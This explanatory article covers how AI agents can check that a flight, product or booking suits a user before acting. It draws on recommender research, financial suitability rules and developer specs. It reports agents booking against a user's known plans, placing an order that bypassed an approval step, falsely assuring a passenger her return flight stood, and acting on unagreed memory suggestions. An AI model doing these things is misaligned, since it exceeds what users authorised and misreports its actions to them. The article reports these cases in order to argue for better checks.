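# How AI agents should establish that an option suits a user before acting on it

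## Why an available or top-ranked option may not suit the user

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and also takes actions for a person, such as booking a table, buying a product, changing a ticket or signing them up for a plan. For each action, it has to pick one of many options, and finding one that suits the person is much harder than finding one that is available. A suitable option meets the person's requirements and serves their goal acceptably well, given what the agent could find out before acting.

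An available option can be wrong for a user because of a single fact about their plans. Annica Benning, a communications professional from San Francisco, left her dinner reservations on a trip to New York to an agent made by the startup Instinct, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Katherine Bindley that Mint carried. The agent told her it had gone ahead and booked a table. Benning made no complaint about the restaurant, but she had other plans that night, and the agent already had that information. She then had to get the agent to cancel and to ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, which the restaurant did.

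### Five claims about an option

When an agent presents an option as good, it may be claiming that the option is available, relevant to the query, ranked first, something the user would like, or suitable for the user. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true even if the next is false.

An agent can support a claim that an option is available by checking live with the seller. City AM's *Google comes for Opentable with AI that books your dinner* describes a UK search feature that looks for tables available at that moment, using listings from partners such as TheFork and Sevenrooms. An agent also has to check that the seller will deal with it, because a seat that a person can buy may not be available to software. According to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, United now requires a human to complete the checkout unless the airline has authorised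 the agent. An available option may still not match the request, as when the agent finds a seat to Madrid for a user who asked for Lisbon.

An agent judges relevance by comparing an item's description with the words of the query. Search engines do this well, but a match proves little about the user. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of shopping advice built on real commercial requests, gave models 1,603 product records from a search platform and added a caution: "Retrieval establishes neither user endorsement nor suitability." Relevance also doesn't determine rank, since every flight to Lisbon on the right weekend is relevant but only one can be listed first.

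The top-ranked option may not suit the user, because the seller may have sorted the list by price, popularity, predicted sales or payment for placement. A list sorted by price puts the cheapest headphones first, for example, but a buyer who cares about sound may dislike them. Agents can still favour the first option. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) reports that one small model, when tested on pairs of cars, picked whichever came first in 25.6% of trials.

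Evidence that the user would like an option has to come from the user. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which people state, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. An agent can be right about either kind and still not know whether the option suits the user. For example, a parent may love a five-seat car that is too small for their family of six.

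Showing that an option suits the user takes the most evidence: the user's requirements and goal, verified facts about the option, and a sound link between the two. Dai and colleagues score these parts separately, checking whether claims about a product follow from the records and whether the product's attributes justify recommending it to this particular user. Across the ten models they tested, 30.8% of failures on required behaviour were unsupported claims about a product, and 22.1% were unjustified jumps from a product's stated attributes to the conclusion that it suited the user. These shares are approximate because an AI-assisted procedure assigned each failure one main cause. Of the replies that passed every settled check on needs and evidence, 13.0% (95% interval: 8.1% to 18.4%) still failed a check on whether the plan would work.

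An option does not have to rank first to suit the user. A suitable flight may be tenth on the page. Several options may also suit the same person. In an example from Hallak and colleagues, a parent needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000, would accept an SUV or a minivan, and would prefer lower running costs. Suppose a forum reply names a Toyota Sienna and a model names a Honda Odyssey. Whether the Odyssey is a good answer depends on its seats, its price and the parent's needs, not on whether it matches the forum reply. The agent therefore needs an option that it can justify.

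### How a recommender produces its ranking

Many of the lists that agents read come from recommender systems, which select a few items from a very large stock. Google's online course for developers describes a common design with three stages:

1. Candidate generation cuts the stock down to a candidate set, the options that the system will actually consider. YouTube's generator goes from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands.
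2. Scoring gives each candidate a number and selects about ten for display.
3. Re-ranking settles the final order.

A ranking score usually predicts something that people do on the platform. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) gives the two standard cases: shops predict how likely a user is to buy an item, and content platforms predict how long the user will watch. These predictions often favour things people want, since people mostly buy what they have some use for. But as Sato notes, a system tuned to purchases may promote products that merely look good. Google's course page *Scoring* lists click-bait among the things to consider when choosing a scoring function, and clicks are a poor guide to what people value.

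An agent that only re-sorts a platform's list cannot recover an item that the platform left out. Sato tested this on household products from Amazon, with a simulated shop recommender and 100 users. The goal was a list of ten suggestions, with five under $19.99 and five at or above it. The shop's own lists met this goal in 16% of cases, and re-sorting them did not change that figure. An agent that collected more candidates by following the recommendations on eight further product pages met it in 64%. A spread of prices is a far simpler target than suitability, but the limit on re-sorting applies to both.

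### Recommenders that start from requirements

*Knowledge-based recommender systems* (Uta, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) compares the two mainstream recommendation methods with an older approach that starts from what the user says they need. Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar tastes liked, and content-based filtering recommends items that resemble those the user chose before. Both depend on past behaviour, which goes out of date. Someone who buys a car every ten years, for example, may want something quite different by the next purchase. A constraint-based recommender instead asks the user for requirements and uses explicit rules to match them to the properties of each item.

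Uta and colleagues illustrate this with survey software, which a customer can buy in five configurations:

| Configuration | A/B testing | Statistics | Multiple choice | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | free |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 100 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 100 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 100 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 100 |

If a researcher requires A/B testing, the comparison of two versions of something, only configurations 3 and 5 qualify. If the researcher also requires multiple-choice questions, only configuration 5 qualifies. No configuration qualifies if the researcher requires a free licence as well, because the only free one has no A/B testing. The system can then explain the conflict instead of offering a configuration that only comes close to meeting the requirements.

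When several items pass the filter, the system has to rank them. *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques* (2021) describes the usual method, multi-attribute utility theory, which evaluates each item on a set of dimensions that matter to the user. Because the system filters before it ranks, a low price cannot make up for an unmet requirement.

Uta and colleagues see such systems as mainly useful for purchases where a poor choice can do serious damage. Their example is a rule that excludes high-risk financial products for customers who are unwilling to take risks. The drawback is the work of setting up, since domain experts and engineers have to write the rules together. A language model may save much of that work by reading requirements from ordinary sentences, but it can also get them wrong. Hallak and colleagues describe a case in which a model correctly records a need for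 six seats but then sets the minimum at five in the constraint it writes.

### Requirements, preferences, goals and assumptions

That error is easy to spot only if the agent keeps different kinds of information about the user apart. In the family-car case they look like this:

- A requirement is a condition that an option must meet; failing it rules the option out. Researchers also call it a hard constraint. The six seats and the $20,000 ceiling are requirements.
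- A preference is something the user would like and may trade against other things, such as lower running costs.
- A goal is the outcome that the user wants the option to bring about. Here it is getting the whole family around at a cost they can bear.
- An assumption is a belief about the user that the agent has added without evidence from the user, for instance that the family drives in snow.

An agent can follow the user's goal and still miss the specific conditions the user set. In the first full run of CARTBench, all ten models scored higher on following the goal than on meeting the conditions. Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged 99.0% on goals and 93.8% on conditions over three runs.

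Assumptions are harder to catch because they resemble reasonable inferences. Hallak and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the request contains evidence for them. If a user mentions harsh winters, the agent has grounds to ask about driving in snow, but not to require all-wheel drive. A web page can also lead an agent to make assumptions. *CAVEAT* (2026) instructs browsing agents to keep only the priorities that the user stated, and not to add new ones because of how a page promotes or places an option.

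An agent may also act on its own earlier suggestion even though the user never agreed to it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines this in a single case study, in which an assistant suggests automatically booking campsites whenever reservations open up and the user never accepts. When the researchers put only that suggestion into the agents' memory, all three models tested made a booking. When the researchers added a label showing whether the user had agreed, DeepSeek and Qwen went back to asking for confirmation, but Gemini still booked.

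### What changes when the system acts

A recommender that displays ten items leaves the final check to the user, who can skip a car with too few seats or a dinner on the wrong night and lose only a moment to each bad suggestion. When an agent acts on an option itself, the user no longer makes that check. Bindley points out that agents break a request into steps and often, for convenience, do not describe those steps. The user may never see which options the agent rejected, or why.

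When an assistant can act for a user, its mistakes can lead to wrong transactions as well as wrong answers. Delta's assistant mostly answered questions about flights until this year, when the airline gave it the power to cancel trips. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* describes the experience of Colleen McCarthy, who says she wanted to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. The assistant confirmed that the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted listed both flights. She says Delta then wanted almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home. This is one customer's account on a travel blog, though her screenshots support the central point. The Star (2026) also reported on a man whose agent left him with a bill he could not pay.

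Approval, the user's consent to one specific action just before the agent takes it, lets the user reject an unsuitable option again, provided that it covers every route to a purchase. After returning a swimsuit, Benning asked the same agent to show her some alternatives. It sent her a link to approve a bikini, and the order went through, though she says she never approved it. She thinks this happened because the agent paid with store credit and the approval step applied only to credit cards. Benning still uses the agent to shop, order cars and book flights, and says it works perfectly 90% of the time. That is reliable enough for people to hand over the task, but it leaves one job in ten in which the agent's own checks have to catch the error.

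### The Lisbon flight

Maya asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon, where she is going to a wedding on Saturday at 15:00. Flight A, the first on the list, costs $420, lands on Saturday at 11:00 and is non-refundable. Flight B costs $520 and lands on Friday at 17:00. Maya has not said whether her family expects her at a dinner in Lisbon on Friday at 20:00, which she would miss if she took Flight A.

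Both flights are available and relevant. Flight A also ranks first, and Maya may well prefer it at first glance because it is $100 cheaper. Her goal is to attend the wedding, so arriving in time is a requirement. Flight A is scheduled to meet that requirement with four hours to spare, but those hours have to cover the airport, the journey to the wedding and any delay, while Flight B leaves 22 hours for them.

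If Maya has to be at the dinner, Flight A fails a requirement and Flight B lands three hours before it. If there is no dinner, she is choosing between saving $100 and having a safer margin, and people can reasonably differ on that. The agent cannot tell from her request which case applies. She would probably notice the problem herself if the agent showed her both flights. An agent that books Flight A because it tops the list assumes that nobody expects her on Friday, and if that is wrong, Maya finds out after spending a nonrefundable $420.

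## What advisers and AI developers require before a choice is made for someone

An agent that books Flight A has guessed a fact about Maya that it could have asked her for. Financial advisers can make the same mistake with a client's savings, and regulators specify in detail what an adviser must first know about the client. More recently, AI developers have begun to publish their own expectations for systems that act on a user's behalf.

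### What US brokers must know about a client

The best-known American rule is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees securities brokers in the United States. Under the rule, a broker who recommends a transaction or an investment strategy must have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the customer. To get that basis, the broker has to look into the customer's "investment profile", which includes:

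- age, tax status, other investments, and financial situation and needs;
- investment objectives and experience;
- time horizon (how long the money can stay invested) and liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need cash);
- risk tolerance, and anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

A broker may skip one of the listed factors only if they have a specific, documented reason to think it is irrelevant to the customer. A broker who still knows too little about the customer must not make the recommendation.

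The rule contains three duties. Reasonable-basis suitability requires the broker to understand a product's risks and rewards well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. Customer-specific suitability concerns whether the product matches the particular customer's profile. Quantitative suitability concerns whether a series of recommendations is excessive as a whole, even if each one looks fine in isolation.

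FINRA has no single test for excessive trading, but one sign it names is a high cost-equity ratio, which is the yearly cost of trading divided by the average value of the account. If a customer holds $10,000 on average and pays $1,500 a year in costs, the investments have to gain 15% a year to cover them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012) applied the duty to avoid excessive trading only to brokers who controlled the customer's account. The current rule dropped that condition, so it also covers a broker who keeps suggesting trades that the customer accepts.

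FINRA explains in its answers to common questions that the rule covers advice to hold a security as well as advice to buy one. An agent makes a comparable choice when it waits for a fare to fall.

Rule 2111 no longer governs most of the recommendations that brokers make to ordinary households. Since June 2020 it has excluded recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote for retail customers. Open Exam Prep's *Suitability Obligations*, a study guide for people entering the industry, lists that regulation's four obligations as disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance. The care obligation keeps the three-part structure of Rule 2111. The regulation also forbids brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's when making recommendations. Otherwise, a broker could recommend a fund that suits the client tolerably well,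 but do so mainly because it pays the broker more.

### How the EU varies the check with the service

Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, covers other services as well as advice and sets a different depth of check for each.

A firm that only executes a client's order for a simple product, such as a listed share, need not assess the client, as long as the client took the initiative and the firm warns the client that it is making no assessment. If the product is complex, the firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, even though it gives no advice. If the answers suggest that the product is inappropriate, or the client won't answer, the firm must warn the client. The directive does not forbid the sale after that warning.

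Before advising a client, an investment firm has to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. This includes how much risk the client will accept and how much loss they could bear. A firm that manages a client's portfolio needs the same information and must apply it to trades the client doesn't see in advance. Its periodic reports also have to explain how the investments meet the client's objectives.

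If a client's information is missing, a firm selling a complex product without advice can warn the client and go ahead. But under detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2016, a firm giving advice may not recommend anything until it has the information it needs. It may rely on clients' answers unless it knows, or ought to know, that they are plainly outdated, inaccurate or incomplete. The firm remains responsible for the suitability assessment when software carries it out.

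In its guidelines on collecting this information, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, tells firms not to rely only on clients' ratings of themselves. Someone who ticks "experienced investor" may never have owned the kind of product in question, so it is better to ask what the client has bought before and whether they understand how the product can lose money. ESMA also expects firms to check for contradictions between answers. It lets them collect less information for simpler and less risky products, which is sensible because even a careful risk questionnaire measures people imperfectly.

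In April 2026, Britain added a lighter form of help called "targeted support". A firm defines groups of customers with common characteristics, such as people with large cash savings and no investments, and prepares a suggestion for each group. The suggestion must suit people with those characteristics, and the firm must make clear that it has not assessed the customer's full individual circumstances. An agent could use group knowledge in much the same way. Most people who fly to a wedding would probably rather not land on the day itself. That is a better starting point than the seller's ranking, but the agent would still be assuming that it applies to Maya.

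### Matching the check to the freedom an agent has

The European rules follow a simple principle: the more a firm decides for the client, the more it has to know about the client. Applied to agents, the principle gives roughly this scale:

| What the agent does | Nearest financial service | What it has to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Buys exactly what the user named | Executing a client's order | That it has the right item, date and price |
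| Buys what the user named, on terms that are easy to miss | Selling a complex product without advice | Also that the user understands those terms |
| Chooses an option within a brief | Giving advice | The user's requirements and goal, and what a mistake would cost them |
| Acts continuously without asking each time | Managing a portfolio | All of this for every action, plus the running total and whether its information is still current |

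If Maya asks for Flight B by name, the agent can confirm the price and book it. If she names Flight A, the agent should make sure she knows the ticket is non-refundable. If she asks for "a flight to the wedding", the agent is choosing for her, so it needs to know about Friday's dinner.

An agent that works continuously can make purchases that are each suitable but excessive together, which is the problem FINRA's quantitative duty addresses. Suppose a user lets an agent sign up for any useful service that costs up to $30 a month. Ten services at that price would cost $3,600 a year, which the agent would miss if it only checked each purchase against the limit.

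The parallel with finance is imperfect because most investment decisions depend on the same few facts about the client, so advisers can work from a fairly stable list. An AI agent has to work out which facts matter for each new task, which is harder than filling in a profile. For example, the choice of flight might depend on a family dinner in Lisbon, which no standard booking form would include.

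Pure execution is also rarer for agents, because an order that seems complete may still leave them several small choices. A client who orders 100 shares of a listed company gets the same shares from any broker, but a user who orders a named pair of headphones leaves the agent to pick the seller, delivery date and returns policy, any of which can make the purchase unsuitable.

The effort involved also limits the parallel. A full profile is worthwhile when a client is investing a pension, but few people would answer ten questions to book a restaurant. Agents need a proportionate check, and the table ranks them only by how much they decide. The check should also depend on the possible loss. An agent with broad freedom to choose a restaurant booking that is free and cancellable needs less evidence than one buying a named ticket that costs a month's rent.

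The biggest difference may be who enforces the standard. Brokers can't disclaim their duties under FINRA's rule, even if a customer signs a waiver, but AI developers write the behavioural standards for their own models and can revise them when they like.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new text's five organising values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

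Faithfulness includes the user's goals, so a model falls short if it follows the words of a request but misses its purpose. A model may fill gaps in a request with what it already knows about the user, but it has to show that it has done so. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the Spec's example of a person comparing job offers. If the person has said before that they value predictable hours, the model may compare the offers on that basis, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

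The same idea appears in OpenAI's advice to developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it launched in November 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible. On that advice, an agent could assume that Maya wants an aisle seat if she can change it later, but it would have to ask her whether Friday evening is free before buying a non-refundable ticket.

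According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent pursuing a goal also needs the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs, like a consultant working under a contract. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the current Spec's example of a business trip to London. Before booking, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

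In other examples in the Spec, the user's instructions seem to let the model act as it sees fit. One user asks it to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service says that only bereaved travellers qualify. The model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Another user has authorised it to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, and one month the supplier's bank details change. The model has to stop, because the user gave that permission for ordinary circumstances, which may no longer apply.

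OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a model should limit side effects, the unintended or incidental consequences of its actions. It should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective, reduce bad surprises and favour reversible steps. The model should balance these aims against finishing the job quickly and well. The October revision moved this principle from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), though it may make little practical difference. A user who wants the cheapest fares and accepts the risk of losing the money can say so once, which gives the agent grounds to buy them.

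OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. In an example from the Spec, reported by Clubic, the model should not push a paid plan on a free user who is short of money and only needs coding advice and help with emails. But other businesses also build agents on OpenAI's models, and their instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, acknowledged that a user's goals may not align with the developer's. For example, a travel company could restrict its agent to partner airlines, and Maya would have to know this to judge the agent's recommendations.

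Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It distinguishes several things a helpful model should attend to. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes someone wants from the exchange, and Claude should interpret them neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the deeper objectives behind the request. Background desiderata are unstated standards that a good answer should meet. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, which is a final goal. The programmer would also expect Claude to keep the program in the same language, which is a background desideratum.

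These categories help an agent judge whether an option suits a user because they cover things that users don't write in a request. Maya's immediate desire is a flight, her final goal is to attend the wedding, and a background standard might be that she doesn't want to change planes at three in the morning. The constitution adds autonomy, the user's right to decide matters within their own life. Claude may voice a concern about a user's choice, but should then respect it. Claude should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

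Both documents describe intended behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not fully match the description. OpenAI calls the Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and has published a set of tests to measure the gap. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. The text can also leave hard cases unresolved. Mowshowitz complains that several principles would support the same answer in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict.

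### Whether a suitability check is paternalistic

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. A suitability check can look paternalistic because the user has asked for a purchase and the agent responds with questions or doubts. Adults often make bad purchases, and usually nobody has the right to stop them. A person may also have reasons they don't want to explain to an agent, and a check that demands those reasons is intrusive even if the agent then makes the booking.

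The main reply is that suitability depends on the user's own goals. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. An agent that asks Maya about Friday is giving that kind of warning, and it doesn't need a view on whether she ought to go to family dinners.

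This reply works only if the agent has understood the user's goals correctly. An agent that infers a deeper goal and then enforces it is paternalistic, whatever the check is called. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise something the user seems to have overlooked, for example before they send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually think as a decision they have already made.

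The other reply is that an informed user can override the warning. Financial rules allow something similar, with limits. FINRA relaxes the customer-specific duty for institutions, but only if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate the risks independently and if the institution affirms that it is using its own judgement. Household customers have no such exemption, but they can still place orders that the broker never recommended. The suitability rule doesn't apply to those orders because it covers only recommendations.

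Suppose Maya insists on Flight A. The agent tells her that it lands 15 hours after the dinner begins, and she replies that she would rather save the $100. She has shown that the dinner was a preference after all, so Flight A is suitable. If she had insisted because she thought Flight A landed on Friday, the agent would have helped her by correcting the mistake.

Suppose instead that she picks a $300 flight that lands at 14:00 on Saturday, an hour before the wedding. The agent warns her that an hour is very little time to leave the airport and reach the ceremony. If she answers that she has only hand luggage and that the church is ten minutes away, the agent should reconsider. But she might just say that she'll risk it. Her goal is still to attend, and the flight looks like a poor choice for that goal, so the agent can't justify booking it by appealing to her goals. It may still book the flight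 because she can override its advice about her own trip and money, but it hasn't established that the flight suits her and shouldn't tell her that it does.

Two instructions from the same person sometimes conflict. Clubic describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and who later asks for a chocolate fondant. Under the Spec, the model respects the earlier instruction by asking one question, then places the order if the user confirms the exception, without making them justify it. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model asks nothing, because the earlier request did not cover that.

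An override means little if the user doesn't understand what they are overriding. EU law lets firms give their warnings in a standard format, which people can easily learn to click past. Maya would learn almost nothing from a notice that a fare "may not meet your needs". She needs to know the arrival time and the dinner it conflicts with, which the agent only has to mention once. She can also override the agent only on matters that are hers to decide. If she were booking for her grandmother, her own willingness to run for a taxi would not be enough to justify the booking.

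### A standard for agents

A user, a developer or a regulator could hold an agent to six conditions when it acts for someone:

1. It knows the requirements and the goal that bear on the choice, and can point to what the user said or confirmed about each.
2. It has checked the facts about the option that those requirements depend on, including terms such as refunds and renewals.
3. It states any assumption that could change the choice, and asks first if the user could not cheaply undo a mistake.
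4. It stays within the actions, spending and time that the user agreed to, and counts repeated actions together.
5. It puts no seller's or developer's interest ahead of the user's, and discloses any limit on the options it considered.
6. If an option seems unsuitable, it explains the specific problem once. It then follows the informed user's decision on matters that are theirs to decide, without calling the option suitable.

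An agent should put more effort into checking that an option suits the user when it has more freedom to choose and when the user could lose more. By this standard, the agent cannot book Flight A on Maya's original request, because it doesn't know whether she has plans on Friday evening and she could not get the $420 back. It can book the flight once she says she has no plans that evening or is willing to miss them.

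## Turning a request into requirements, preferences and open questions

An agent that goes straight from Maya's message to a flight search has no reason to notice that it doesn't know her plans for Friday. Before it searches, it should write down what she said, what it inferred from that and what is still missing. If it waits until it has seen the flights, it may interpret her request to fit the first fare listed.

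### Writing down the request

Hallak and colleagues propose a structure for such a record. They represent a model's response to a request q as

A(q) = (F, B, C, P, I, I_filtered, R)

where the letters stand for:

- F: facts that the user stated or that the request directly supports.
- B: beliefs that the model adds. These are either inferences, which have evidence in F, or assumptions, which come from the model's general background knowledge.
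- C: hard constraints, which are the user's requirements.
- P: preferences, with any priorities the user gave.
- I and I_filtered: the candidate set, and the candidates left after the model applies C.
- R: the ranking or recommendation, which leads to the final pick.

An agent can fill in F, B, C and P before it looks at a single product. The structure has no place for what the agent doesn't know, so an agent that is going to act needs to add one. The procedure then has five steps:

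1. Copy each fact from the request and keep the user's numbers. "Six seats" should not turn into "a large car".
2. Write each inference next to the fact that supports it. If no fact supports it, list it as an assumption.
3. Make something a requirement only if the user's words or goal show that an option without it would fail. If the wording could mean either a requirement or a preference, mark it as undecided.
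4. List the preferences, but don't invent priorities. Someone who asks for a "large and cheap" car has not said how much space they would give up to save money.
5. List the unknowns that could change which option suits the user. Assumptions and undecided items are a good start, but the agent should also consider how an option could meet every listed requirement and still defeat the goal.

In the family-car request, "SUV or minivan" is a requirement, as are the six seats and the $20,000 limit. The open questions include whether the parent would buy a used car and how much more they would pay now to save on fuel later.

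### Ways to misread a request

Hallak and colleagues list 19 ways in which product advice can fail, in six categories:

| Category | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Facts | Omits a relevant fact; invents one; changes who holds a preference or reverses it |
| Beliefs | Draws an inference that the facts don't support; presents its own assumption as the user's; adds a belief that contradicts the request |
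| Requirements and preferences | Omits a requirement; gives it the wrong value; confuses requirements with preferences; doesn't admit that no option can meet them all; rules out a type of option that the user allowed |
| Candidates | Considers too narrow a set; includes something that doesn't exist or isn't available; includes something from the wrong tier |
| Filtering | Discards an option that meets the requirements; keeps one that doesn't |
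| Ranking | Goes against the user's priorities; contradicts its own explanation; picks differently when given the same request again, though this need not be an error |

Eleven of the 19 are errors about facts, beliefs, requirements or preferences. The family-car request shows how much damage these errors can do even if the agent makes no mistakes about the products.

If a request for six seats becomes "at least five" in the constraints, the filter keeps five-seat cars and the ranking picks the one with the lowest running costs. Hallak and colleagues wrote an automatic check for this error that compares the numbers in the request with those in the constraints and flags any that differ by more than 10%. It catches the change from six seats to five, a 16.7% difference, but would miss a $20,000 budget that had become $21,500, a 7.5% difference. Hallak and colleagues describe the tolerance as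 a prototype heuristic. An agent that spends money should require an exact match.

The model can also turn "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only". This error is harder to see because the result may be a good six-seat SUV. The parent may miss a better minivan, and if no SUV meets the other requirements, the agent may wrongly report that no vehicle does. The record helps locate the error. Listing only SUVs isn't necessarily wrong if the constraints allow both types and the SUVs meet the request. But if a suitable minivan was on the list and then disappeared, the agent filtered it out wrongly.

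Requiring all-wheel drive only because winters are harsh can exclude suitable minivans, since the family may drive only on cleared roads or find winter tyres sufficient.

A model can test an inferred requirement by checking whether someone could sensibly say the same words and not want what it inferred. Many people with harsh winters drive without all-wheel drive, so a user who mentions harsh winters doesn't necessarily require it. But a parent who needs to seat six people can't accept five seats, so a sixth seat is a requirement.

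Hallak and colleagues suggest checking first for omitted, invented or distorted facts, assumptions wrongly attributed to the user, and too narrow a set of candidates, because an early error affects everything after it. After correcting one of these errors, the agent should redo the steps that depended on it.

Writing down the facts does not by itself produce better advice. Hallak and colleagues gave one model a ready-made list of facts for 400 car requests, and its picks matched forum recommendations 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% without the list, though agreement with a forum is a weak measure of quality and the model could rewrite the list. A model may also rely on assumptions that it never writes down. A better reason to write down the facts is that the user or another program can check them before the agent spends anything.

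### What an agent can learn without asking

Xu and colleagues distinguish historical data, which an agent has before the task begins, from interaction data, which it gets during the task. An agent can use historical data to fill some gaps in a request without asking the user, but different kinds of historical data support different conclusions.

A calendar is good evidence of the plans it lists but poor evidence that the user has no others. If Maya's calendar had an entry for dinner in Lisbon on Friday, the agent could be fairly confident that she had plans. If Friday were blank, she might still have accepted the dinner invitation over the phone. The agent also has to check the calendar for every date that the task affects.

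Past purchases show what someone chose from the options and prices available at the time. If Maya bought the cheapest fare on her last three work trips, she may like saving money, or her employer may require the cheapest fare.

Saved memory often mixes what the user said with what the agent concluded. The agent has to label each item as one or the other, or in a later task it may mistake its own guess for something the user said.

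### Why behaviour is imperfect evidence of preference

Even an accurate record of what someone did may be misleading about what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody takes it away.

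They turn this into a model of a person browsing a site, such as a video feed. The person has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
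- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side go on to the next one regardless.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes W. Adding the two phases gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

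If the expected value would be negative, the person stays away from the site altogether. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results look like this:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| More compulsive still | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

A site that only counts views can't distinguish the two cases with 13 items, although the person benefits more than three times as much from one as from the other. If the site keeps making its content more compulsive, views rise to 15 and then drop to zero when the person quits.

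The site in this model makes this mistake even though it is trying to make people happy. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in working for the user would make the same mistake if it re-ranked the site's content using only the user's activity. An agent that learned Maya's tastes from her clicks would make it too.

Behaviour is still some evidence of what a person wants. The host can safely refill the salad, and an agent can give more weight to a choice that someone made slowly, between real alternatives, than to an hour of clicking. The model is also only a theory, and it assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which someone who enjoyed their long evening of videos might dispute.

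Evidence from Twitter, now called X, suggests a gap between users' behaviour and their stated preferences. The platform's ranking algorithm predicted actions such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2023 study of 806 American users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

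Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

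The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Scrolling through a feed is also more impulsive than booking a flight, so the gap may be smaller for purchases. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users and described engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people state.

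Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence, and economists often trust behaviour more because what people say may not predict what they do. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. An agent therefore needs evidence from both statements and behaviour, and it needs to label which is which. It can use a past purchase to support "Maya may prefer cheap fares", but not "Maya requires the cheapest fare".

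### When a saved memory no longer applies

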